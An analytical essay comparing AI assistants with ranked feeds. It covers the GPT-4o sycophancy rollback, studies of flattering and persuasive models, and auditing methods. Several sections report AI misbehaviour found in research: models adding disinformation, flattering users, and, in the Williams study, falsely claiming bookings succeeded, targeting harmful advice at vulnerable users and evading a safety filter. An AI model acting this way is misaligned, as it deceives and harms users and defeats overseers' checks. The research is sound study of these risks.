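### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

The best-documented case of training for approval going wrong is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that for each update, engineers try many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model. For this update, the candidates included changes to how the model used user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal.

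OpenAI trains on several reward signals, and their relative weights determine which replies score highest. Suppose a candid reply to somebody's business plan scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 1.2. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the candid reply wins by 1.04 to 0.64. If it has a weight of 1, the flattering reply wins by 1.6 to 1.2. The flattering reply wins at any weight above 0.6, even if nobody intended to reward flattery.

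These scores are invented, but OpenAI's diagnosis follows the same pattern. The company believes that its main reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check and that the changes together weakened that signal, although each had looked useful alone. It also says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

The update then went through the usual checks. It did well in automated tests of ability and behaviour, and the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who talk to each model before release said that it felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its written principles for the model already discouraged it. Managers weighed the good test results against concerns that nobody could quantify,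 and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. The faulty model had praised people, but it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

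OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to staff who try the model by hand. It did not promise to stop using thumbs data, which it still described as often useful. An earlier company post, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces on OpenAI's forum, explained more briefly that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

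According to The Decoder's summary of a later New York Times investigation, the company called the new version HH, and it won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was sycophantic. Return visits are a form of engagement, so engagement helped to get the model released after approval had shaped it in training. The same summary reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success for ChatGPT.

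The April update also can't be the whole explanation. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, describes emails that Sam Altman and other executives received in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Earlier versions were probably too agreeable for some people as well.

Besides collecting thumbs ratings, ChatGPT sometimes shows people two replies and asks which they prefer. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that it did this millions of times a day. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the results, and people involved in the training thought this explained a large part of the model's popularity. Versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much on internal tests of science and reasoning. Users were rewarding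 something other than ability, most likely the manner of the replies.

OpenAI still seems interested in such signals. Newsday reported that in December 2025 Altman sent staff a "code red" memo asking for a faster, more reliable and more personalised ChatGPT, and the Journal's account connects that memo with user signals of this kind. OpenAI's posts about the episode do not give the weight of user feedback before or after the rollback, so they do not show how much later models learned from it. In January 2026 the company promised not to optimise for time spent, but that promise does not cover approval or return visits.

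### Advice about people's own conflicts

OpenAI withdrew one model, but milder flattery is common across the industry. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), the Stanford-led team of Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers on 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. They chose only Reddit posts whose readers had decided the poster was in the wrong. A language model then judged whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

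The models endorsed users "49% more often" than people did. That figure appears to be the average of three gaps in percentage points: 48 on the advice questions, 51 on the Reddit posts and 47 on the harmful acts. On the advice questions, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, so on this reading the models did so about 87% of the time. Semafor's article seems to describe this study, and if so, its "twice as often" probably comes from that comparison. On the Reddit posts, the human figure was zero by design, and the models sided with the user in about half the cases.

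These rates cover only replies that took a clear side. For the typical model, that was 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. A model that gave no verdict on most questions and endorsed the user on the rest would look very sycophantic. The Reddit result is the easiest to interpret because those posts ask for a verdict.

The team then tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers assigned half of them to a model that endorsed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial products do, and the other half to a model that questioned it.

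People who had talked to the agreeable model felt about 1.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

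This is weaker than a finding that people choose the flattering model, because each participant used and rated only one model. The ratings also measure whether people intended to return, not whether they did. The experiments had no neutral model, because test readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The 13% gap is therefore between an agreeing model and a disapproving one, and it might be smaller for a balanced assistant.

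The researchers could not know who was right in the participants' own quarrels either, so some of the people whom the agreeable model made more confident may have been right. The other two experiments avoid this problem because participants imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit readers had already judged their side to be wrong. Belief in being right rose by 62% and 43% in those experiments, compared with 25% in the live conversations.

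Warm, chatty replies moved people's judgements as much as dry ones did, and replies that participants believed came from a person had the same effect. OpenAI's testers had worried about style, but this evidence suggests that style matters much less than whether the reply takes the user's side.

### Training on simulated readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained generators on a simulated audience and observed how their output changed, which none of these studies did with any audience. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with eight billion parameters, write social media posts about news articles, sales pitches for products and statements for political candidates. Each model wrote two versions of every item, and twenty copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing a person described in a short biography, chose between them.

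In the simplest training method, the researchers kept the version most readers preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the readers' comments on both versions. They then had each trained model compete with the untrained version on 1,024 new articles, and used GPT-4o to flag posts containing disinformation, meaning invented or altered facts.

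The paper's best-known result is a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gain means the trained model's post won 57.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a draw. Disinformation rose from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. Both results come from Qwen under the second training method. The table also covers the other combinations, including a repeat in which the simulated readers had only an age, sex, income and similar attributes.

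| Model and simulated readers | Win rate, choices only | Change in disinformation | Win rate, choices and comments | Change in disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, biographies | 55.4% | +139.2% | 57.5% | +188.6% |
| Llama, biographies | 52.8% | −14.7% | 52.4% | −28.9% |
| Qwen, demographic attributes | 52.4% | −11.9% | 55.7% | +77.4% |
| Llama, demographic attributes | 55.1% | −25.1% | 55.8% | −3.4% |

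Training made the posts more popular in all eight cases, but disinformation rose in three and fell in five. Llama invented facts in more posts before training (7.78%) than Qwen did after it. Some inventions were small. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80.

Populist language in the campaign statements and misleading claims in the sales pitches rose more consistently, in all eight cases, though several of the sales increases were small enough to be noise. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, and the simulated readers never asked for lies. An audience that rewards exciting claims but cannot check them is enough to lead models to make some misleading ones.

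A simulation like this can show that a training signal allows a harm and that an instruction to be truthful does not prevent it, but not how often the harm would occur on a real platform. GPT-4o-mini may prefer text that resembles its own style, and changing the description of the readers reversed one of Qwen's results. Real readers can also look facts up, complain or stop following an account. The researchers checked their sales pitches with people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated rate. They did no such check for the social media posts, which produced the largest figure.

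A generator pushed to hold users' attention can write false posts itself, whereas a ranker can only promote those that people have already written, as Twitter's ranking promoted angry tweets.

### Changing what the user wants

Posts and replies change a user's tastes, though rankers and reward models usually treat those tastes as fixed. A system optimized over a long enough period can score higher by making the user easier to please.

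Suppose a woman reacts to 30% of gardening clips and 20% of political outrage clips, and each outrage clip she sees raises her chance of reacting to the next one by a percentage point, up to 50%. A ranker that maximises her next reaction always shows gardening and gets 30 reactions from 100 clips. A ranker that maximises her total reactions over 100 clips shows only outrage. It starts out behind, breaks even after 21 clips, and gets about 45 reactions by the hundredth. By then she reacts to outrage more often than to gardening, so her engagement data would seem to justify the choice.

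X's published ranker scores each post by the reactions it is likely to get now, so its scoring does not directly reward this investment. The same is true of a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since it scores one reply at a time. The incentive returns when a company trains on whole conversations or on return visits. It can also return with no change to the training, if managers keep whichever version brings more people back after a month. OpenAI's tests of HH selected between versions in this way, though there were only a few to choose from.

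Simulations show that recommender systems can have an incentive to change users' preferences. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), Evans and Kasirzadeh used reinforcement learning to train a recommender of political content on simulated users. It learned to polarise them with its early recommendations, because polarised users were then easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found that penalising unwanted shifts could prevent such behaviour while still keeping simulated users engaged. The researchers in both studies wrote the rules for how the simulated users changed, so the results don't show how much real people would change.

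The same reasoning applies to generated replies, which offer more ways to act on it. El and Zou point out that a model that learns to write what people prefer also gains influence over what they will prefer later, which they say could be good or bad. They did not test this. The Stanford study comes closest to a test, since a single conversation changed how sure people were that they had behaved well. Someone who leaves more certain may be less patient with a critical reply next time, and would then rate agreement even higher. Nobody has followed users long enough to find out.

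### When approval is a better signal than clicks

Asking Twitter users what they wanted gave researchers better guidance than Twitter got from tracking what those users did. In ChatGPT, though, users' approval helped to produce flattery. The Twitter users were judging posts that mostly concerned other people, and they were asked what they would like to see in future, whereas a person who rates advice about a quarrel with their sister is partly rating a judgment of their own behavior.

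Ratings are also more reliable when the user can check the answer. A programmer who runs the suggested code knows within a minute whether it works, so a thumbs-down from that person can be trusted. Someone who asks whether a symptom is serious can only judge whether the reply sounded right. Their approval is closer to a measure of how confident and comforting the reply was, and a company that trains on it should expect more confident and comforting replies.

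Clicks are a less reliable guide for some users than for others. On X, they seem to misrepresent Democrats' values more than Republicans'. On Reddit, ranking by clicks keeps showing unreliable publishers to people who already read them, and a credibility rule would help those people most. Asking them what they want may not help, because people who trust a poor source will say they want it. Moehring's compromise works by adding a judgement that doesn't come from the user.

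Cheng and colleagues found no group, by age, gender or personality, that was unaffected by an adviser's agreement. People who saw the adviser as objective were more susceptible, and participants often described the flattering model as fair or honest. Approval is therefore least reliable from the users who trust the assistant most. Harm to a small minority of users may also not show up in the average rating.

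A good signal must also vary, and Chai's star ratings hardly did. Feeds have too few survey answers, but companies have learned to predict the missing ones. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms agreed that many platforms already do this and that it can improve retention. They also cite an experiment in which ranking hostile posts lower on Twitter did not reduce likes and shares.

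An assistant's developer could borrow the method by asking users a week later whether the advice on the quarrel had helped. This would capture some of what a thumbs-up misses. Few people would reply, and some would have forgotten the advice, but those who replied would know whether their sister was speaking to them again.

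## Is generated content more personal than a ranked feed?

Generated replies are more personal than a ranked feed in one sense, because an assistant can comment on a user's own business plan and no existing post does. But people who predict that tailored replies will hold attention better usually also expect the assistant to know its users, remember them and learn from them, which feeds have done for years.

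### Four ways to personalise

A feed personalises by choosing different posts for each user. There are about 10⁷¹ ways to pick 35 posts from 1,500 candidates, and the candidates also differ between users, so two people who open X at the same moment may have no post in common. Each probably sees a selection that no one else sees, although the posts weren't written for them.

Generated content need not be personal. People who ask how to get red wine out of a carpet will get much the same answer, and Kuaishou stores its generated videos so it can show one video to many users.

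An assistant can adapt its wording within a conversation. Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord is keeping her deposit. The first reply will be general. If she adds that she has photographs from the day she moved in and needs a good reference, the next reply can use both facts.

An assistant can also draw on earlier conversations. Some products insert old chats, or parts of them, before the new message. Others keep a memory profile, a short text about the user extracted from past chats. If the tenant once mentioned that she hates confrontation, the assistant might draft a letter instead of advising her to telephone.

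Finally, a developer can train a model on feedback from a group of users or from one person. Pooled ratings change the model for all of them. A separate copy of a large model for every user would cost far too much, so researchers have tried giving one shared model a small set of numbers for each person, which training adjusts to that person's choices. X's ranker is similar in that one shared model takes each user's history as an input.

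Ranked feeds can remember users and learn from them, as assistants do, but adapting the wording to each user requires generation.

### What each system knows about a user

A feed learns mostly from logged behaviour. A heavy user of X who sees 350 posts a day produces about 4,900 records in two weeks, mostly unintentionally. The records can reveal interests that the user would never mention or has not noticed, but they seldom show the reason for an interest. For example, a person who watches six videos about divorce may be considering a divorce or may be a family lawyer.

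An assistant has fewer records of a user than a ranked feed does, but the user wrote them on purpose. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students send their everyday questions to one chatbot for two weeks, and each sent 90 messages on average. In a single message, a user can explain that they are getting divorced, why, and what the children know. People tell an assistant such things in confidence, although the company may store them.

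Ninety messages were enough for language models to form a fair picture of many of the students. The researchers had two models guess each student's politics from the conversations, then asked the students to judge the guesses. The students found GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses reasonably accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Both models guessed personality more accurately than politics, which few of the questions were about.

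Companies increasingly combine what users tell assistants with data on what they do elsewhere. Jain and colleagues note that Google's Gemini can draw on a user's web searches, and that the Meta AI app uses people's activity on Facebook and Instagram. A company with both an assistant and a feed can have both kinds of information, so what users confide in assistants is not a permanent advantage over feeds.

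### Testing tailored models on the people they were tailored to

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested training on individual feedback. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries rated replies from 21 language models and described the behaviour they wanted from AI. Two years later, 530 of them returned to talk to models that the researchers had prepared using the 2023 data.

The starting point was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. One version stayed as it was. The researchers trained another on everybody's pooled ratings. A third learned from the same ratings but also had a code for each person, a set of numbers that the software puts in front of the person's message:

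person's code = w₁ × component 1 + w₂ × component 2 + … + w_K × component K

All users share the same components, and only the weights w differ from person to person. The model can therefore learn something about a person from a few ratings, because it only has to estimate which mixture of common tastes fits them. Training minimised a weighted sum of two losses, one using the person's own code and one using a generic code, so that the model would also work for new users.

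Without new training, the last version used a prompt that described the user, either by facts such as age and employment or by a summary of the user's earlier ratings and conversations. Some participants got a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, which made little difference.

Each participant talked to all four versions side by side on several topics, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often people preferred each version's first reply, and how each version compared with the unchanged model after the whole conversation.

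| Version | Preferred first reply | Rating, 0–100 | Weekly price people said they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 22.0% | – | – |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Pooled ratings plus individual codes | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |

About three quarters of the gain in ratings came from training on everyone's choices. The individual codes added roughly 1.5 points out of 100, which is probably not due to chance, but few users would notice the difference.

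Reply length explains part of the pattern. The versions with new training wrote first replies of about 355 characters, compared with 306 for the unchanged model and 262 for the one with a description in its prompt. An extra 100 characters raised the odds that people would choose a reply by 57%. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled version lost more of its advantage than the individual one, and the penalty for prompting disappeared in the rankings. Individual tailoring therefore seems to have an effect beyond making replies longer.

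The individual version also drew longer conversations than the unchanged model, but the pooled version did not. This is rare evidence that tailoring affects engagement as well as approval, although people had to talk to all four versions and the session took under an hour. The version people used most matched their stated preference only 30% to 39% of the time.

Kirk and colleagues had about 46 ratings per person. A feed gathers that many reactions in two visits, so we can't infer much from the experiment about what a company could do with years of data on each person.

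Training on ratings also made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale scored by another language model, and more likely to present themselves as a friend. Participants rewarded both traits, but they rewarded specific advice about twice as much as flattery. The trained models had also become more specific, so some of what they learned from the ratings was useful.

People also judged the methods themselves, and they preferred to be asked for their tastes. They rated methods that use stated preferences or explicit judgements at 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer tastes, as feeds mostly do, from behaviour, chat history or psychological traits.

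### Persuasion experiments

Researchers have run much larger tests of tailoring in political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 issues. People rated their agreement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that in people who had no such conversation.

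The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest added the person's starting opinion, and their reasons for it, to the prompt. In another, they trained models on earlier conversations and nine facts about each person, such as age and political party. In the most elaborate, a reward model with all of this information chose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

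| Change to the persuader | Extra persuasion, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personal information, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Reward model choosing among 12 to 20 drafts, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, against a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Reward model choosing among 12 drafts, open models | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.50 |

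No personalisation method added more than one point in any of the three studies. The reward models in the table were used for best-of-N selection, as Chai's were, but to change opinions rather than lengthen conversations. With commercial models, this selection added little more than personal information did, perhaps because the models' drafts were similar.

Adapting to a person can still matter. Every persuader in the table, including those with no personal information, read what the person wrote and answered it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. A conversation also contains more arguments than a short message, so adaptation doesn't explain the whole difference. The extra personal data added only a little to what the model could already learn from the user's replies.

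In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic facts about its opponent. When GPT-4 had those facts, the people debating it had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than people who debated a human. If half of the people facing a human moved that way, 64.5% of those facing GPT-4 with the facts would have done so. A version of the paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

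Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and could have been due to chance. Personalisation may not explain the difference, because the headline figure compares a personalised AI with a human, and a result that passes a significance test can differ only slightly from one that fails it. The later study compared AI with AI and had almost a hundred times as many participants, so its estimate deserves more weight.

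*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. It also raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as the canvassers did. The study did not compare personalised and unpersonalised AI.

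The AI used much the same method with everyone. It supplied facts quickly, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Its advantage was significant in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants. Human persuaders said that in most of their conversations they relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. If one approach works on nearly every kind of person, there is less to gain from tailoring.

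In the same experiments, a slowed-down AI held people in conversation longer than debaters did without persuading them any better. The researchers slowed one AI to a debater's pace, with messages of about 55 words and a wait of 92 seconds. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had practised against the AI. Yet people stayed for 6.4 exchanges with the slow AI, compared with 6.5 with the fast one and 4.7 with the debaters. The participants were paid, their conversations were limited to ten exchanges, and nobody measured whether they would have come back.

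Sales can also be mistaken for engagement. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose sponsored products 22.4% of the time on a search page and 26.8% with a chatbot that merely listed those products first, a difference that chance could explain. The figure rose to 61.2% only when the chatbot actively tried to sell them.

### Memory and agreement

If tailoring makes an assistant more appealing, one reason may be that the assistant agrees more with users when it has information about them. Jain and colleagues tested this with the students' two weeks of messages. They took ten conflicts from the Reddit forum used in the Stanford study, again choosing cases in which readers had blamed the writer. They then had five models answer as though the student were asking. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the student had done anything wrong.

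Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with the student's actual chat history, and with a memory profile that software extracted from that history. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | No background | Chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
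| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full history it came from. But the profile prompt also included an instruction to personalise, which may have caused much of that effect. Unrelated conversations with no information about the student also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini, so some of the change comes from putting a long text before the question. The test used only ten conflicts, and the researchers had to build their own memory system because companies do not give outsiders access to theirs.

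*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found the same ordering with invented conversations. Across three memory systems and five language models, memory led to more sycophancy than plain chat history, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. A summary may leave out details that would have given the model a reason to disagree, though the experiment does not prove this.

Some agreement is correct, which complicates counts of how often models agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, counted only agreement with claims that deserved a correction or a caveat. The researchers wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and gave them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A profile of a different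 user barely changed it, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message.

The effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. It also ranged across models from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Together with GPT-5.1's result in the student experiment, this range suggests that developers can build memory without adding much flattery. However, the users and their messages were synthetic, so the figures do not show how often real people receive such replies.

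Neither of these experiments supports the idea that memory makes an assistant give in on everything. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalised replies to the Reddit conflicts contained more emotional validation and more hedging, but they did not accept the writer's framing more often. On a set of open-ended questions, they accepted it less.

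Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked whether users' choices push models towards agreement. In Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between two replies, the more agreeable reply won in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable in 19.8%, and the rest were ties. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user's claim was valid, which makes ordinary approval data look less dangerous than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. But replies that endorsed mistaken moral claims also had a clear advantage in these votes.

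### Training on simulated thumbs

Memory changes what a model writes after training. A model trained on approval from users it can tell apart may also learn to treat them differently, and an experiment showed that this can go badly wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies.

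The researchers used Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, a training method that learns from single replies marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of replies to compare. They built about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. In each round, the current model talked to users played by another language model, which gave thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made the praised kinds of reply more likely, and the new model went into the next round.

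| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, even with practical advice |
| Booking a trip, with a booking tool that fails | Replies that did not admit the failure | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a harmful first step, such as smoking | The conversation after a step that turned out pleasantly | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
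| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice cases. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on.

At this stage every simulated user rewarded bad replies. That is implausible for therapy, where many people value a hard truth, so the researchers changed the mix of users in that setting alone. Most users now rewarded good advice, and a minority, which the researchers called "gameable", rewarded encouragement. The background text described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

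Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while treating the rest normally. In one example, the same model gave opposite advice for two user descriptions that differed only in character traits. The model still targeted users when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, because it could use other cues.

Even if only 2% of users are gameable, training can teach a model to give them harmful replies. Suppose a good reply scores 1 with an ordinary user and 0 with a gameable one, and a harmful reply scores the reverse. A model that always gives good advice averages 0.98, and one that always gives harmful advice averages 0.02. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the replies it rates highly averages 1.00. That is only 0.02 better than always giving good advice, but if the cues are clear, the model can learn to do it without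 scoring lower with ordinary users. A manager who looked only at the average rating would see a slight improvement.

Harmful behaviour also rose in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The researchers had spent less effort tuning the training for these models and expected more tuning to produce stronger effects.

They then tried to prevent the harm. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes. The model instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York, and the filter was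 less likely to catch this.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly did not detect the change. Scores often stayed close to the original model's even when all the simulated users had been gameable, and the difference disappeared when only 2% had been. Models also trained on safety examples sometimes scored better than the original while still giving harmful replies in the therapy setting.

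When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the text usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so this is weak evidence that the model was scheming. But it suggests that a developer could read such reasoning and be reassured.

The experiment's main weakness is that no real person took part. The researchers decided which users would reward harm and wrote the cues that identified them, so the results show how training responds to such feedback but not how common that feedback is. The researchers also acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. Simulated users also predict individual preferences poorly. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o simulated each participant using that person's real conversations, but it picked the person's favourite model only 40.1% of the time, compared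 with 25% for random guessing and 68.8% for the person's own ratings.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. Such a minority seems likely to exist, since Cheng and colleagues found that many people prefer an adviser who takes their side. A real assistant may not have cues about its users as clear as a written character description. A memory profile could supply them, and Williams and colleagues mention memory as a way for one user's feedback to shape replies that only that user sees.

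Later work supports the general finding more than the claim that models target particular users. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) trained a model on conversations with simulated users, 10% of whom were biased, and the model's deception rate rose from 26.9% to 30.5%. The experiment measured an average and did not test whether the model singled out the biased users. In *PRISM-X*, real participants made their models only mildly more flattering, but the researchers did not look for harm aimed at a few participants. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2% experiment with real users or a current commercial model.

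## Is generation harder to audit than ranking?

Williams and colleagues could detect their model mistreating 2% of its users because they had written those simulated users themselves. Finding the same behaviour in a product already in use requires an audit, a check by someone who did not build the system or by a separate team with access to it. Assistants are harder than feeds to observe in ordinary use but easier to experiment on, so neither is harder to audit in every respect.

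An auditor needs to know what the system showed, to whom, what it would have shown otherwise, and which objective the company gave it. Suppose a feed shows a 14-year-old girl 40 posts about extreme dieting in one day. If a newest-first feed would have shown her six, the ranking added the other 34. If a regulator knows that the platform ranks by predicted watch time, it also knows what the company would have to change. When one of these facts is missing, the company has an easy defense, such as saying that her friends wrote the posts.

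### Auditing a feed

The cheapest method is to open test accounts, which researchers call sock puppets, and record what the platform shows them. The auditor can then compare what it shows two new accounts that differ only in whether they watch diet videos to the end. But these accounts usually follow fixed rules, and according to *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), this makes their behaviour less varied and more predictable than people's. The paper's remedy is to have an AI agent run each account according to a detailed description of a person. This makes the behaviour richer, but the auditor still needs evidence that real people behave that way.

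Recruiting real users avoids that problem. The browser extension that Milli and colleagues used also fetched the newest tweets, so they could compare each volunteer's feed with an alternative. But an extension can't record the feed in a phone app, and most people use feeds on their phones. Europeans can also demand a copy of their data from a company under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and donate it to researchers. That copy may list the videos a person watched, but seldom the ones the ranker left out. Volunteers may also differ from people who would never share their history.

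Published code can reveal a system's objective, which the other outside methods cannot. X's code, for example, shows how much weight the ranker gives a predicted reply. But Li and Gao had to train their own copy of the ranker to test those weights, so their results describe a system like X's, not the feed any particular user saw.

A company's own experiments can supply all four facts, and the 2020 Facebook experiment by Guess and colleagues came close. Meta knew what each volunteer saw and randomly assigned volunteers to the usual ranking or a newest-first feed. But the ranking changed during the test. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the November election to reduce the reach of untrustworthy news. For part of the three-month experiment, the usual ranking was therefore more cautious than normal. The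 experiment may understate how much unreliable news Facebook's ordinary ranking spreads, and it can't show how the changes affected time spent.

Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" because the outside researchers depended on Meta for the data and for knowledge of how the system worked. Even full access doesn't guarantee a good decision. OpenAI had every fact it needed about its faulty GPT-4o update but still released it.

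### What changes when a model writes the replies

Auditors can reuse the labels they give posts, because many users see the same ones. If 10,000 users each see 35 posts, that makes 350,000 views, but there may be only 20,000 different posts to label. A credibility rating for a newspaper covers everything it publishes. If 10,000 users each receive 35 replies from an assistant, there are up to 350,000 different texts, and nobody has rated any of them. Auditors can have another language model grade the replies, but it will make some errors.

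Generated replies are also private. Strangers can find and report a harmful post, and journalists can count its likes, but a harmful reply usually has one reader, who may not think anything is wrong with it.

Assistants generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good reply on one try and a bad one on the next. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt one time in ten, an auditor must run that prompt 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing one at least once.

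Memory also makes generated replies harder to audit. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) notes that audits of ordinary search engines found little personalisation, which made it simple to compare users. But the AI agents in its case study cited sources that matched a user's preferences or political party. People often don't know how much these agents have stored about them, so an agent's answers may change for a reason that neither the user nor the auditor can see.

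An assistant's objective is also harder to find than a ranker's. A ranker applies its weights to every request, so a company can log them beside each post. An assistant's reward model is used during training, and afterwards only its effects remain, spread across billions of numbers in the network. Best-of-N selection is an exception, because the rejected drafts and their scores exist when the reply is sent. If a company logged them, an auditor would have a record as good as a feed's, including what the user would have seen otherwise. Kuaishou's stored adverts are also easier to inspect than private replies.

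Assistants are easier to test by experiment than feeds. An auditor can send an assistant the same prompt thousands of times, or invent two users who differ in one trait and compare the replies. Experiments on a feed are harder to control because new posts arrive by the minute and each visit changes the account's history. A researcher can also download an open model such as Llama and repeat the test in ten years, when today's proprietary models may no longer exist.

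Auditors can even measure flattery without deciding who is right. One test takes a quarrel from the Reddit forum used in the Stanford study and pairs it with a version rewritten to reverse who was at fault. An assistant that sides with the writer both times must be wrong once. The nearest equivalent for a feed would be to post both versions and see which the platform promotes, but other users' reactions would affect the result.

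### Testing the app that people use

Most audits of assistants use the API, which lets software send prompts directly to the model, instead of testing the app. This is cheap and fast, but it measures something slightly different from the product.

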